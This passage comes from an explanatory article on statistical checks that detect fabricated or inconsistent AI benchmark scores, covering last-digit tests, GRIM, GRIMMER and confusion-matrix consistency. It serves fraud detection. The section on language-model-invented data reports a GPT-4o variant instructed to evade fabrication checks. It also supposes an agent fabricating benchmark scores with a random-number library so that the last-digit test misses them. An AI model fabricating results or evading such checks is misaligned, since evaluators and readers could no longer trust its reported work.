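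But Phillips and colleagues doubted that errors had made the last digits uneven. Authors often drop a final zero, so 0.30 becomes 0.3. Journals prefer significant results, which favours values such as 0.01 and 0.02. An author whose result is close to 0.05 may add a decimal place to show whether it is above or below, which removes some of the 5s. When Phillips and colleagues split the p-values at 0.05, the last digits of the 201 larger ones were almost perfectly uniform, and all of the unevenness was in the 170 smaller ones. Part of that comes from the split itself, because a p-value below 0.05 with two decimal places can't end in a digit above 4.

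The first analysis used the wrong formula. The second used the right one, but nobody had good reason to expect uniform last digits, so with enough data the test was bound to reject uniformity.

Dropped zeros can affect benchmark tables too. If a spreadsheet displays 64.0 as 64, an analyst who takes the rightmost digit will record a 4 instead of a 0.

### Two conditions for uniform digits

For the last digits to be uniform, the values must first spread over more than one cycle of the last digit. The cycle length L is the distance over which the last digit runs through all ten values: 10 points for whole percentages and 1 point for percentages with one decimal place. Suppose the values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Wrapping the number line around a circle of circumference L puts all values with the same last digit in the same place. A narrow bell curve covers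 only part of the circle, but a wide one wraps around several times and its overlapping layers even out. The density at position x on the circle is

(1/L) × [1 + 2e^(−2π²s²/L²) cos(2π(x − μ)/L) + smaller terms].

The 1 inside the brackets is the uniform part. The unevenness scales as exp(−2π²s²/L²), so it shrinks very quickly as s grows. The table gives the shares of the most and least common digits when the mean lies in the middle of one digit's interval.

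| Standard deviation ÷ cycle length | Most common digit | Least common digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | almost 0% |
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A standard deviation of half a cycle is therefore enough for most purposes. ORI's three counts have a standard deviation of about 32, or three cycles. To check their own cell counts, Pitt and Hill simulated Poisson data of similar size and found that the last digits were uniform.

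Devstral-2 on nano-agent, from the SWE-bench runs described earlier, had a mean score of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. When scores are reported to one decimal place, that standard deviation spans 1.1 cycles of the last digit, which is plenty. In whole percentages it spans only 0.11 cycles, and more than 99% of run scores would fall between 61 and 66, so almost none would end in 0, 7, 8 or 9. Scores from many different models might span 50 points and easily meet the condition.

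Second, the score step must be much finer than the printed unit. If someone reads a ruler to the nearest 0.2 inches, every last digit is even, and honest measurements look invented. In *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, Walter and Richards illustrate this problem with 50 real distances on a map of Texas, from the town of Brady to the state border. The X² for the last digits was 8 when they measured to 1/64 inch, but 89.6 when they estimated the same distances to the nearest quarter inch.

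They also made up a second table of 50 distances, with decimals that weren't based on any measurement. Its last digits gave an X² of 6.8, so it passed by a slightly wider margin than the real table. Converting inches to kilometres could change the result for the real data. The converted distances passed with one map scale but failed with another, where X² was 21.2. The invented distances passed with both scales.

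### Which digits a benchmark score can end in

On a benchmark of N right-or-wrong items, the possible mean scores over R runs are 100/(NR) percentage points apart. An analyst can find which last digits are possible by listing these scores and rounding them. For 500 items and one decimal place, the analyst only needs to list the scores between one whole percentage point and the next, because the same decimals repeat in every point.

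With a single run, possible scores are 0.2 points apart, so the last digit is always even. The two runs of Qwen3.7 Max described earlier, at 70.6% and 72.8%, fit this pattern.

Seventeen honest scores like these are certain to fail the test. The smallest possible X² is 17.7, which occurs when the scores spread as evenly as possible over the five even digits (counts of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3), and it is above the threshold of 16.9. The average X² for n scores is n + 8, so about half of honest tables with nine or so scores would fail. The 120 separate run scores from the SWE-bench study would give an X² of at least 120 and a p-value below 1 in 10²⁰.

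With a mean of three runs, the total number of solved items is out of 1,500, and the step is 1/15 of a point. There are 15 possible scores in each point:

- .000 rounds to .0, and .067 and .133 both round to .1.
- .200 rounds to .2, and .267 and .333 both round to .3.
- .400 rounds to .4, and .467 and .533 both round to .5.
- .600 rounds to .6, and .667 and .733 both round to .7.
- .800 rounds to .8, and .867 and .933 both round to .9.

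Each odd digit comes from two possible scores and each even digit from one, so each odd digit appears 13.3% of the time and each even digit 6.7%.

When a score is the mean of five runs, the possible scores are 0.04 points apart, so each point contains 25 of them. Scores ending in .16, .20 and .24 round to .2, and those ending in .28 and .32 round to .3. This pattern repeats every 0.2 points, so each even last digit accounts for 12% of the possible scores and each odd one for 8%.

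These patterns depend on how many possible scores round to each printed value. With one decimal place, each printed value covers an interval 0.1 points wide, which contains an average of NR/1,000 possible scores for R runs of N items. If that isn't a whole number, some printed values get one more possible score than others. Three runs of 500 items give 1.5, so each printed value gets either one or two. Ten runs give exactly 5, so the last digits are uniform. When NR/1,000 is large, one extra score makes little difference.

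The next table applies the same method to smaller benchmarks. It assumes that the scores are spread widely enough that all possible totals are about equally likely. The last column shows the number of honest scores at which the average X² reaches the 5% threshold.

| Items | Runs averaged | Score step (points) | Last digits at one decimal place | Scores needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
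| 500 | 1 | 0.2 | Even digits only, 20% each | 9 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.067 | Odd 13.3% each, even 6.7% each | 73 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.04 | Even 12% each, odd 8% each | 199 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | All ten digits, 10% each | Never |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Always 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.33 | 0, 3 and 7, a third each | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | Even digits only, 20% each | 9 |
| 30 | 1 | 3.33 | 0, 3 and 7, about a third each | 5 |
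| 30 | 3 | 1.11 | Every digit except 5, about 11% each | 73 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.67 | 0, 3 and 7, about a third each | 5 |

More runs don't always increase the number of possible last digits. On 30 items, the average score over three runs can end in nine different digits, but the average over five runs can end in only three, because with 150 answers it changes in steps of two-thirds of a point. A table that includes benchmarks of different sizes will mix these patterns.

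The rounding rule can also affect the last digit. The average score over four runs of 500 items changes in steps of 0.05 points, so half of all possible scores lie exactly between two printed values. If the evaluator always rounds halves up, the last digits are uniform. Some software rounds halves to the nearest even digit, so 63.15 and 63.25 both become 63.2, and even digits are three times as common as odd ones. Walter and Richards mention this rule and put the excess of even digits at 20% in ordinary data, where exact halves are rarer.

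### Correcting the expected digits

One fix is to replace the expected count of n/10 per digit with the counts expected from N, R and the rounding rule. Suppose a table lists 20 single-run scores on 500-item benchmarks. Five end in 0, three in 2, four in 4, six in 6 and two in 8. The standard test gives an X² of 25 and a p-value of about 0.003. But only the five even digits are possible, so each has an expected count of four, and the test has four degrees of freedom instead of nine. The corrected X² is 2.5, and the p-value is 0.64.

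If the scores cover a narrow range, some totals are more likely than others. The analyst should then simulate scores with the right mean and scatter, round them and count the last digits. The simulation accounts for both conditions, but it requires N, R, the rounding rule and a reasonable estimate of the scatter. For an average over several benchmarks, the analyst also needs the number of items in each.

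The last-digit test can give a false alarm even when its null model is correct. The SWE-bench study averaged ten runs of 500 tasks, which should make the last digits of its mean scores uniform, yet six of the twelve means end in 4. If the digits were uniform, only about 0.5% of such tables would have any digit appear six or more times. The researchers recorded every attempt behind these scores, so readers don't need to infer the scores' origin from their digits. The pattern is likely a coincidence, and anyone who searches enough tables will find similar ones.

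The other repair is to compare the doubtful numbers with undisputed ones produced in the same way. Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues (2005), in *Are these data real?*, did this with two medical trials. Reviewers had raised doubts about one, which tested a diet rich in fruit and vegetables on 831 heart patients. The other tested a blood pressure drug, and they took 838 patients from it. Within each trial, they compared the last digits of measurements taken from the treatment and control groups before treatment began. Patients were randomly assigned to the groups, so any rounding habit should have affected both equally.

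Height in the drug trial shows why comparing the groups helps. People had rounded the heights so heavily that X² was 239 in one group and 251 in the other, which would be overwhelming evidence against uniformity in the standard test. But they had rounded in the same way for both groups, and comparing the groups' last digits gave a p-value of 0.83. In the diet trial, the last digits differed significantly between the groups for 14 of 22 variables.

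Al-Marzouki and colleagues write that digit preference "in itself is not evidence of misconduct". Even a difference in digit preference between groups could arise if different staff recorded each group, though that would be odd in a trial whose staff supposedly didn't know who was in which group. They concluded that the diet data were fabricated or falsified only after finding that the groups also differed in their averages and, even more clearly, in their variances.

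The equivalent for a benchmark would be another table with the same items, number of runs and rounding, over a similar range of scores. An evaluator's own earlier results would be ideal if the item records still exist. The analyst doesn't need to know how often each last digit should appear, but does need many scores. Suppose all ten last digits are equally likely in honest scores and a fabricator never ends a score in 0 or 5. The standard test would need about 63 invented scores for an 80% chance of detecting this, and a comparison with a reference table would need about 70 scores in each table. Many papers report fewer comparable scores than that.

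### Repeated values

A related method examines whole numbers instead of last digits. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, measures how often values repeat with the average frequency,

Σ f² / Σ f,

where f is the number of times each distinct value appears. The values 11, 15 and 15 have frequencies of 1 and 2, so the average frequency is (1 + 4)/3, or 1.67.

Simonsohn applied the test to experiments that encouraged Chinese factory workers to use more hand sanitizer. The researchers had reported the amounts to a hundredth of a gram. To estimate the expected repetition, he split each weight into whole grams and decimals, then repeatedly shuffled the decimals among the observations and recalculated the average frequency. In one study, 23 of 10,000 shuffles produced at least as much repetition as the reported data. In another, the probability of that much repetition was below one in a million.

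The shuffling leaves the frequency of each decimal unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on the uneven last digits that Simonsohn and his colleagues had already found in the same data. Simonsohn also tried the method on real weights from an unrelated study and on simulated data, and it flagged neither. The first two authors asked the journal to retract the sanitizer paper.

Benchmark scores repeat naturally because few values are possible. If the chance that two scores match is q, the expected average frequency of n scores is 1 + (n − 1)q. Two runs of Devstral-2 on nano-agent would solve the same number of tasks about 5% of the time, so ten genuine runs should have an average frequency of about 1.5.

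Shuffling can account for this on some benchmarks. With 500 items, any whole percentage can go with any of the five possible decimals, so shuffled scores are still possible scores. The scores must also span several points, or the decimals will depend on the whole number. With 30 items, shuffling fails because it creates scores that no run could produce (3.3% and 6.7% are possible, but 3.7% and 6.3% are not) and so spreads the scores too thinly. For 40 honest single-run scores spread over the whole range, the average frequency would be about 2.3, but shuffling would predict about 1.4. Simonsohn notes that shuffling needs data with more precision than necessary, and that for counts the analyst needs a different null distribution.

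### Numbers that suit the test better

Evaluators often record other quantities that resemble ORI's radioactivity counts much more closely. A long agent run may use millions of tokens, and the total will usually change by thousands between repeats. The total moves in steps of one token and its last digit cycles every ten, so every digit should be about equally likely. Running times in milliseconds and training losses with several decimals also tend to vary over many cycles of the last digit.

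Some scores also qualify for the last-digit test. The flight-delay scores described earlier have four decimal places. Their step is tiny because it depends on the number of pairs of flights, not the number of flights. Their standard deviation across complete repeats was more than ten cycles of the last digit. But retraining finished programs moved the scores by only about a fifth of a cycle, so the last digits of scores from retraining would cluster, and a single digit could account for a fifth of them.

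Partial credit helps the last-digit test if it varies continuously, as on the benchmark that scores programs by the share of running time they save. A rubric that allows half marks just halves the gap between possible scores.

Token counts and run times can also have uneven last digits for innocent reasons. If many answers reach a limit of 32,768 tokens, their lengths will all end in 8. Tasks that time out will share a time limit, and a log may record time only in whole minutes. An analyst should remove capped values and check an undisputed log from the same software before expecting uniform digits. Papers also tend to round token counts to figures like "1.3 million", which removes the useful digits, so the test is more likely to work on raw logs than on published tables.

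### Digits that language models invent

The last-digit test is based on how people make up numbers. Language models may make them up differently, and the evidence so far is mixed.

In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to create a fake trial comparing two types of cornea transplant. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the data and found that too many patients' ages ended in 7 or 8. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a blog post about the same data, reports uneven second and third digits in two variables. It also lists flaws that can be found without a digit test: some patients' names didn't match their sex, operations took place at weekends and no values were missing.

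Better instructions removed most signs of fabrication in a later experiment. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for fictional eye trials and ran 304 checks on them. The checks found 103 signs of fabrication, including seven repetitive last-digit patterns. The researchers then built a custom version of the chatbot with detailed instructions for avoiding detection. Its 12 datasets showed only 14 signs in 304 checks, and four passed as authentic. That rate of 4.6% is about what honest data would show if every check had a 5% false alarm rate.

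Models have digit preferences when they write numbers directly. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open models on seven numerical tasks whose correct answers contained all digits equally often. The models produced too many small digits, much as Mosimann's volunteers favoured 1, 2 and 3. The paper examines whether the models learned this from their training text, since small leading digits are more common than large ones in many real-world numbers, a pattern known as Benford's law.

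But when the task is simply to write random digits, the bias can be slight. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance on Random Number Generation Tasks* (2024) analysed 10,000 sequences from ChatGPT and found a fairly balanced mix of digits. The average digit was 4.492, compared with the 4.5 expected of random digits and 4.537 for sequences that people wrote in an earlier study.

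Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the best model matched 40% of the distributions and the median model matched 7%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models matched none. These tests compared entire distributions, so they don't measure how uneven the last digits were.

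Zhao and colleagues note that the usual solution is to have the model write a short program that calls a random-number library. An agent that can run code could fabricate scores the same way. If it drew them from a normal distribution with a suitable standard deviation and rounded them to one decimal place, their last digits would be uniform and the last-digit test would not detect the fabrication.

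Newer models can also generate data that matches given summary figures. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (2026) gave three models summary statistics for patients with hip fractures and asked them to generate matching records. The real patients had a mean age of 85.6 with a standard deviation of 7.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced both figures exactly, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close. All three were much worse at reproducing relationships between variables that the prompt hadn't specified.

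Huang and colleagues found that results tables invented by language models for language-processing papers had fewer decimal places on average than human tables. Human tables averaged 1.6, GPT-4o's 1.0 and a small Qwen model's 0.8. This makes the last-digit test harder to apply, because with each decimal place a table lacks, the last digit takes a ten times wider range of scores to run through 0 to 9. Three doctoral students who tried to pick out the fake tables from a mixed set of 50 did only moderately better than guessing.

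On many benchmarks, real scores don't have uniform last digits, so uniform digits would be suspicious. For example, a single run on 500 right-or-wrong items can't produce a score with an odd last digit. If an agent invents ten such scores and draws the last digits uniformly, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is odd. One impossible score is enough to show that the score, the stated number of items or the description of the scoring is wrong. With means of three runs, odd last digits should be twice as common as even ones, but it would take about 65 invented scores to have an 80% chance of noticing that they aren't. With means of five runs, the ratio of even to odd digits should be 3 to 2, and it would take about 190 invented scores to have the same chance of noticing that it isn't.

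## Arithmetic checks on means, standard deviations and item counts

The coarse steps between possible scores invalidate the last-digit test, but they also make some scores impossible. An analyst can identify impossible scores with whole-number arithmetic, without calculating how likely they are to occur by chance.

### Checking a mean with GRIM

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the best-known check of this type, granularity-related inconsistency of means (GRIM), in *The GRIM Test* (2017). It applies to means of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers must add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a whole number divided by the number of answers. Right-or-wrong marks are also whole numbers, so a run score must be a whole number divided by N.

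Suppose a paper reports a score of 72.3% for one run on 500 items. The test has three steps:

1. Undo the rounding. The exact score was at least 72.25% and below 72.35%.
2. Multiply by the number of attempts. The model solved at least 361.25 items and fewer than 361.75.
3. Look for a whole number in that range. There isn't one, so the score is impossible.

On a 500-item benchmark, solving 361 items gives 72.2% and solving 362 gives 72.4%, so a single run cannot score 72.3%. If the score is a mean of R runs on N items, the analyst multiplies it by NR instead of N to find the total number of items solved. With three runs, a reported mean of 72.3% puts that total between 1,083.75 and 1,085.25, so it could be 1,084 or 1,085.

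The low-variance and last-digit tests both need a model of how honest scores vary. GRIM doesn't, because the number of solved items is always a whole number, even if the items differ in difficulty, the runs share a seed, or two models fail the same questions. GRIM has no p-value or false-alarm rate, because an honest score can't fail if the paper describes it correctly.

For the same reason, GRIM cannot detect many of the problems described earlier. The mean of the best three runs out of ten is still a mean of three whole numbers, and a contaminated model still solves a whole number of items. Someone who invents a mark for every item and averages the marks correctly will also pass.

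Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent psychology articles. Of the 71 they could test, 36 contained at least one mean that didn't fit the stated sample size, and 16 contained several. Fabrication is unlikely to be that common, so most of these failures were probably mistakes or incomplete descriptions.

### How many scores are impossible

The power of the test depends on how many printed values no total can reach. A percentage with one decimal place can take about 1,000 values between 0 and 100, and NR attempts give about NR possible totals. As long as NR is below 1,000, the totals round to different values, so the share of impossible percentages is about

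1 − NR/1,000 with one decimal place, or 1 − NR/10,000 with two.

This is a version of the general formula for whole-number data in *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016). It is also the chance that the test rejects an invented score with randomly chosen decimals.

The table applies the formula to four benchmark sizes. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year. HumanEval has 164 problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks.

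| Items | One decimal, 1 run | One decimal, 3 runs | One decimal, 5 runs | Two decimals, 1 run | Two decimals, 3 runs | Two decimals, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 91% | 85% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| 164 | 84% | 51% | 18% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 91.8% |
| 198 | 80% | 41% | 1% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| 500 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |

If someone invents five single-run scores on 198 questions and reports them to one decimal place, the chance that all five correspond to a whole number of correct answers is about 3 in 10,000. If each score is presented as a mean of five runs, all five will almost certainly pass. Averaging improves the estimate of the model's ability, but it also puts possible scores closer together. At one decimal place, a mean of two or more runs on 500 items can take any value. A second decimal place restores most of the check's power. For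 three runs on 500 items, means of 72.27% and 72.33% are possible, but the other eight values from 72.25% to 72.34% are not.

A final zero can therefore change the result of the check. A mean of 72.3% from three runs on 500 items passes, but 72.30% fails. If a spreadsheet has dropped the zero, an analyst who reads 72.3 as a one-decimal figure will miss the problem. Adding a zero that was not in the original figure will make a valid mean fail.

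GRIM is strongest on small benchmarks, where it is hardest to tell models apart. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compares agents on 33 tasks from AssistantBench. For a standard test to find a significant difference between two agents, one must succeed on at least six tasks that the other fails, even if the reverse never happens. Six tasks are 18.2 percentage points, but the best and worst scores in the data are only 15.2 points apart, so no two agents could differ significantly. However, about 97% of one-decimal percentages are impossible for a single run on 33 right-or-wrong tasks, so an invented score would very likely fail GRIM.

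The same paper uses a 48-task version of SWE-bench. An analyst who knows only a benchmark's name may therefore not know N.

### Checking a standard deviation with GRIMMER

The standard deviation across runs must also be consistent with whole numbers of solved items. In the two runs of Qwen3.7 Max described earlier, for example, the agent solved 353 and 364 of the 500 tasks, a mean of 71.7%. For two runs, the standard deviation is the difference divided by √2, so a difference of 11 tasks gives a standard deviation of 7.78 tasks, or 1.56 percentage points.

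If a paper reported 71.7 ± 1.41 as the mean and standard deviation of two runs on a 500-task benchmark, it would be wrong. A mean of 71.7% implies that the two runs solved 717 tasks in total. Because 717 is odd, the two runs' counts must differ by an odd number, but a standard deviation of 1.41 points requires a difference of exactly ten tasks.

Jordan Anaya extended GRIM to measures of spread and called the result GRIMMER. He had a computer list the variances of many small sets of whole numbers, and found that the possible values repeat in a pattern and that each variance fits only certain means. Aurélien Allard later derived a similar test with algebra. Let x be the number of items solved in a run, T the total over R runs, and s the standard deviation measured in items. Rearranging the usual formula for s gives

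Σx² = (R − 1)s² + T²/R.

The left side is a sum of squared whole numbers, so the right side must be a whole number. It must also be even if T is even and odd if T is odd, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is even or odd.

Allard measured how much this adds to GRIM by testing about 11 million combinations of mean, standard deviation and sample size, with two decimal places and 5 to 50 answers. GRIM ruled out 76% of them. The new conditions ruled out another 12%, half of those GRIM had let through.

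Now suppose a paper reports 72.3 ± 0.27 for three runs on 500 items. GRIM accepts the mean, with a total of 1,084 or 1,085. If the ± figure is the usual standard deviation, the calculation for 1,084 goes as follows:

- A figure of 0.27 points could have been anything from 0.265 to 0.275 before rounding, which is 1.325 to 1.375 items.
- Squaring this and multiplying by R − 1, or 2, gives 3.51 to 3.78.
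- T²/R is 1,084²/3, or 391,685.33.
- The sum of squares must therefore lie between 391,688.84 and 391,689.11.

The only whole number in that range is 391,689. It is odd and the total is even, so no three runs fit. For a total of 1,085, the only candidate is 392,412, which is even while the total is odd, so no three runs fit that total either.

With so few runs, listing the possible results is easier. The table shows the closest sets of results that add up to 1,084, with three statistics an evaluator might print after the ± sign. The population standard deviation divides by R instead of R − 1.

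| Items solved | Run scores (%) | Sample standard deviation (points) | Population standard deviation (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361, 361, 362 | 72.2, 72.2, 72.4 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 360, 362, 362 | 72.0, 72.4, 72.4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 360, 361, 363 | 72.0, 72.2, 72.6 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 359, 362, 363 | 71.8, 72.4, 72.6 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 360, 360, 364 | 72.0, 72.0, 72.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
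| 359, 361, 364 | 71.8, 72.2, 72.8 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

A total of 1,085 gives the same figures, because its sets of runs are mirror images of these. The value 0.27 doesn't appear in either standard deviation column, but it is the standard error of runs scoring 72.0, 72.0 and 72.8%. A reader who found "± 0.27" in a paper could conclude that it isn't a standard deviation over three complete runs. Most likely, the evaluator reported a standard error without saying so.

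Listing the results is also more reliable than the formula. A standard deviation of 0.37 points meets both of Allard's conditions, since the sum of squares could be 391,692, but no three whole numbers produce that standard deviation. Anaya found no simple repeating pattern for samples of two, three or four, which are common numbers of benchmark runs. A short program that tries every set of run totals doesn't need such a pattern.

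GRIMMER can work where GRIM has no power. For three runs on 500 items with a mean of 72.3%, only 17 of the 100 two-decimal standard deviations below 1 point are possible. Between 1 and 2 points, 40 of the 100 are. The test weakens because, as Anaya explains, taking a square root squeezes larger values together. With one decimal place it is almost useless, since the only impossible value below 1 point is 0.0. (Three identical runs would have a mean of 72.2% or 72.4%.)

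Neither check could have found anything wrong with the twelve SWE-bench configurations that failed the low-variance test as a group, because their means and standard deviations are calculated over ten runs and reported to only one decimal place.

When the ± figure comes from a single run, the standard error over right-or-wrong items depends only on the mean and the number of items, N. For 72.4% on 500 items, it is √(0.724 × 0.276/500), or 2.0 points. If a paper reports a different value as this standard error, either the value or the label is wrong.

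### Scores that must share one confusion matrix

Some evaluations test how well a system sorts cases into two classes, such as a safety filter that labels requests harmful or harmless. The evaluator might report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy is the share of all requests the filter labels correctly, sensitivity is the share of harmful requests it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless requests it lets through. All three are calculated from one confusion matrix, a table that counts the right and wrong decisions in each class.

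Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 50 positive and 150 negative cases. The reported sensitivity of 0.8400 requires 42 correct positives, and the reported specificity of 0.9400 requires 141 correct negatives. That makes 183 correct decisions out of 200, so accuracy must be 0.9150. No set of decisions could produce these two scores and an accuracy of 0.9133, even though 0.9133 would look plausible in a paper.

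A reader can sometimes check a reported accuracy without knowing the class sizes. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. An accuracy of 0.95 is therefore inconsistent with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92.

Kovács and Fazekas (2023) describe *mlscorecheck*, free software that automates such checks. The user enters the scores, their precision and a description of the test set. For each possible number of correct positives, the program works out how many correct negatives each score would allow. If no pair of whole numbers fits every score, the scores are inconsistent. The program supports 20 scores for a single test set, including the three above.

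Here too, the check rules out more when scores are given to more decimal places. Baygin and colleagues tested an accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 against 100 positive and 900 negative cases. Nine combinations of true-positive and true-negative counts fit these scores, but only one fit when the same scores were written to four decimal places.

The method has exposed a problem in research on retinal vessel segmentation, in which software marks the blood vessels in photographs of the eye. The useful part of each photograph is a disc. The dark pixels around it make up about 30% of the image, and any program can recognise that they contain no vessels. Some researchers counted these pixels when calculating accuracy and specificity, which raised their scores, and others left them out. Researchers usually didn't report which pixels they had counted.

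*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* summarises a test of published scores under two assumptions about how the pixels were counted. About 30% of the scores fitted neither assumption. Each of the others fitted exactly one, which showed how the pixels had been counted for that score. Kovács and Fazekas report that more than 100 papers are affected because their rankings compared scores calculated with different denominators for the same images, a flaw that can be explained without suspecting fabrication.

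The method can also suggest what went wrong. One paper on predicting premature births used a data set with 38 positive and 262 negative records. It reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, averaged over five parts of the data. None of the 918 ways to divide the records into five suitable parts could give those scores.

The paper's authors had also generated artificial positive records, which brought the number of positives to 244 and made the scores possible. This supports an earlier investigation's conclusion that the authors had probably added the artificial records before dividing the data, so that near-copies of test records ended up in the training set.

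Fazekas and Kovács describe their tests as "numerical rather than statistical", with no chance of a false positive. That is true only if the user describes the experiment correctly. When Baygin and colleagues entered genuine scores averaged over five parts of a data set as if they came from one pooled set, the program reported an inconsistency. They recommend a separate category, "not assessable", for cases where a reader doesn't know how the authors combined their results.

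### Honest scores that fail

A failed check shows that a number is inconsistent with its description, and either could be wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five conditions for using GRIM. The data must be whole numbers, the mean must be a direct average of them, and the analyst must have the right sample size, number of decimal places and rounding rule. The paper advises stating any failure conditionally. For the earlier example, an analyst could write that 72.3% is impossible if it comes from one run on 500 right-or-wrong items.

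**Dropped items.** SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, according to SWE-bench, but laboratories have often scored fewer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's results covered 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covered 489. Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16, some of which need network access, don't run reliably on its systems. Anthropic fixed the problem for later models and used all 500.

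A score of 72.3% is impossible with 500 or 489 tasks but possible with 477 (345 solved) or 484 (350 solved). Exactly half of the 24 totals from 477 to 500 allow it. An analyst who assumes that every laboratory used all 500 tasks will flag about half of the honest scores from smaller sets. Accepting any total would let almost every score pass.

Several scores from the same table can reveal how many items were in an unknown subset. If ten single-run scores all come from that subset and cover a wide range, a wrong total has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting all of them. Kovács earlier used the same idea on retinal images to estimate how many pixels researchers had counted.

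To show that leaving out 16 tasks makes little difference, Epoch AI's page gives GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard as 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% on the remaining 484. If these are single-run scores, neither is possible, because 59.9% of 500 is 299.5 and no whole number out of 484 rounds to 59.8%. But 299 out of 500 is 59.8%, and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the two figures, which doesn't affect Epoch AI's point.

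A paper can avoid confusion about how many problems were scored by giving the counts. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a system for checking a model's reasoning, reports that its researchers selected 200 problems but lost nine to crashes and six to content filters. The system certified answers to 105 of the remaining 185, or 56.76%. A reader who assumed a total of 200 would think this figure impossible, because every score on 200 problems is a multiple of 0.5%.

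**Undisclosed averaging.** GRIM-style checks can make a possible average look impossible if the analyst uses the wrong denominator. Wisman and Shrira reported experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk checked the averages of their attractiveness ratings, treating each participant as having given one whole-number rating, and several appeared impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings. Doubling or tripling the denominator made some of those averages possible.

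A benchmark score averaged over several runs can be mistaken for a single-run score. Four of the twelve mean scores in the SWE-bench study, such as 63.5%, end in an odd digit, which would be impossible for a single run. If Bjarnason and colleagues hadn't stated the number of runs, a reader might have thought these four scores were errors.

The explanation that a score was averaged over several runs is hard to test. The *GRIMMER* documentation for the R package scrutiny includes six invented averages from 40 people, three of which fail GRIM. All six pass if each person answered three questions, but this is no evidence that the averages are right, because every mean of 120 answers reported to two decimal places passes GRIM. Similarly, averaging over runs could explain any one-decimal score on 500 items, so the evaluator would have to show the separate runs.

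**Averages over subsets.** Suppose a model solves 152 of a benchmark's 200 coding tasks and 206 of its 300 math tasks. Its score over all 500 tasks is 358/500, or 71.6%. Averaging the two category scores, 76.0% and 68.7%, gives 72.3% instead. Both are legitimate summaries, but GRIM applies directly only to the 71.6%.

If a benchmark gives partial credit, a single half mark can make a score of 72.3% on 500 items possible, because the model could then earn 361.5 marks. If half marks are the smallest unit, GRIM still works when the number of items is doubled in the calculation. It doesn't work when credit varies continuously.

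Rounding a score twice can produce a value that no whole number of solved problems gives. A model that solves 128 of HumanEval's 164 problems scores 78.0488%. If a log records this as 78.05% and someone later rounds it to one decimal place, the reported score becomes 78.1% instead of 78.0%. Rounding each run before averaging causes larger errors. If three runs on 30 items solve 20, 20 and 23 of them, the mean score is exactly 70%. Rounded to whole percentages, the run scores are 67%, 67% and 77%, and their mean is 70.3%, which is impossible for 90 attempts.

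GRIM can reject a correct score when the exact percentage falls halfway between two rounded values. On the 48-task version of SWE-bench, 27 solved tasks are exactly 56.25%. GRIM usually assumes that halves round up, to 56.3%, but R rounds them to the nearest even digit and would print 56.2%. The standard test rejects 56.2% because the only matching total, 27, lies exactly on the excluded upper limit. For percentages reported to one decimal place, exact halves can occur only when the number of attempts is a multiple of 16.

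*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* calls such results borderline failures but still counts them as failures. One of its examples is a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and whole-number scores. The reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 fail the test, but the exact values could have been 5.675 and 5.775 if the software rounded halves down. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values, so the borderline means were not the only evidence.

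An analyst who doesn't know the rounding rule can accept halves rounded up or down, as the R package scrutiny does by default. This weakens the check only slightly, because with 48 tasks, about 94% of one-decimal percentages are still impossible.

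## How much a flagged result proves

Unlike a GRIM failure, a failed low-variance or last-digit test shows only that, if the null model is right, honest results would rarely look like this. To judge whether someone invented the numbers, a reader also needs to know how often invented results look like this and how common invented results are.

### From a p-value to a probability of fabrication

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag points to fabrication:

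likelihood ratio = P(flag, if fabricated) / P(flag, if honest).

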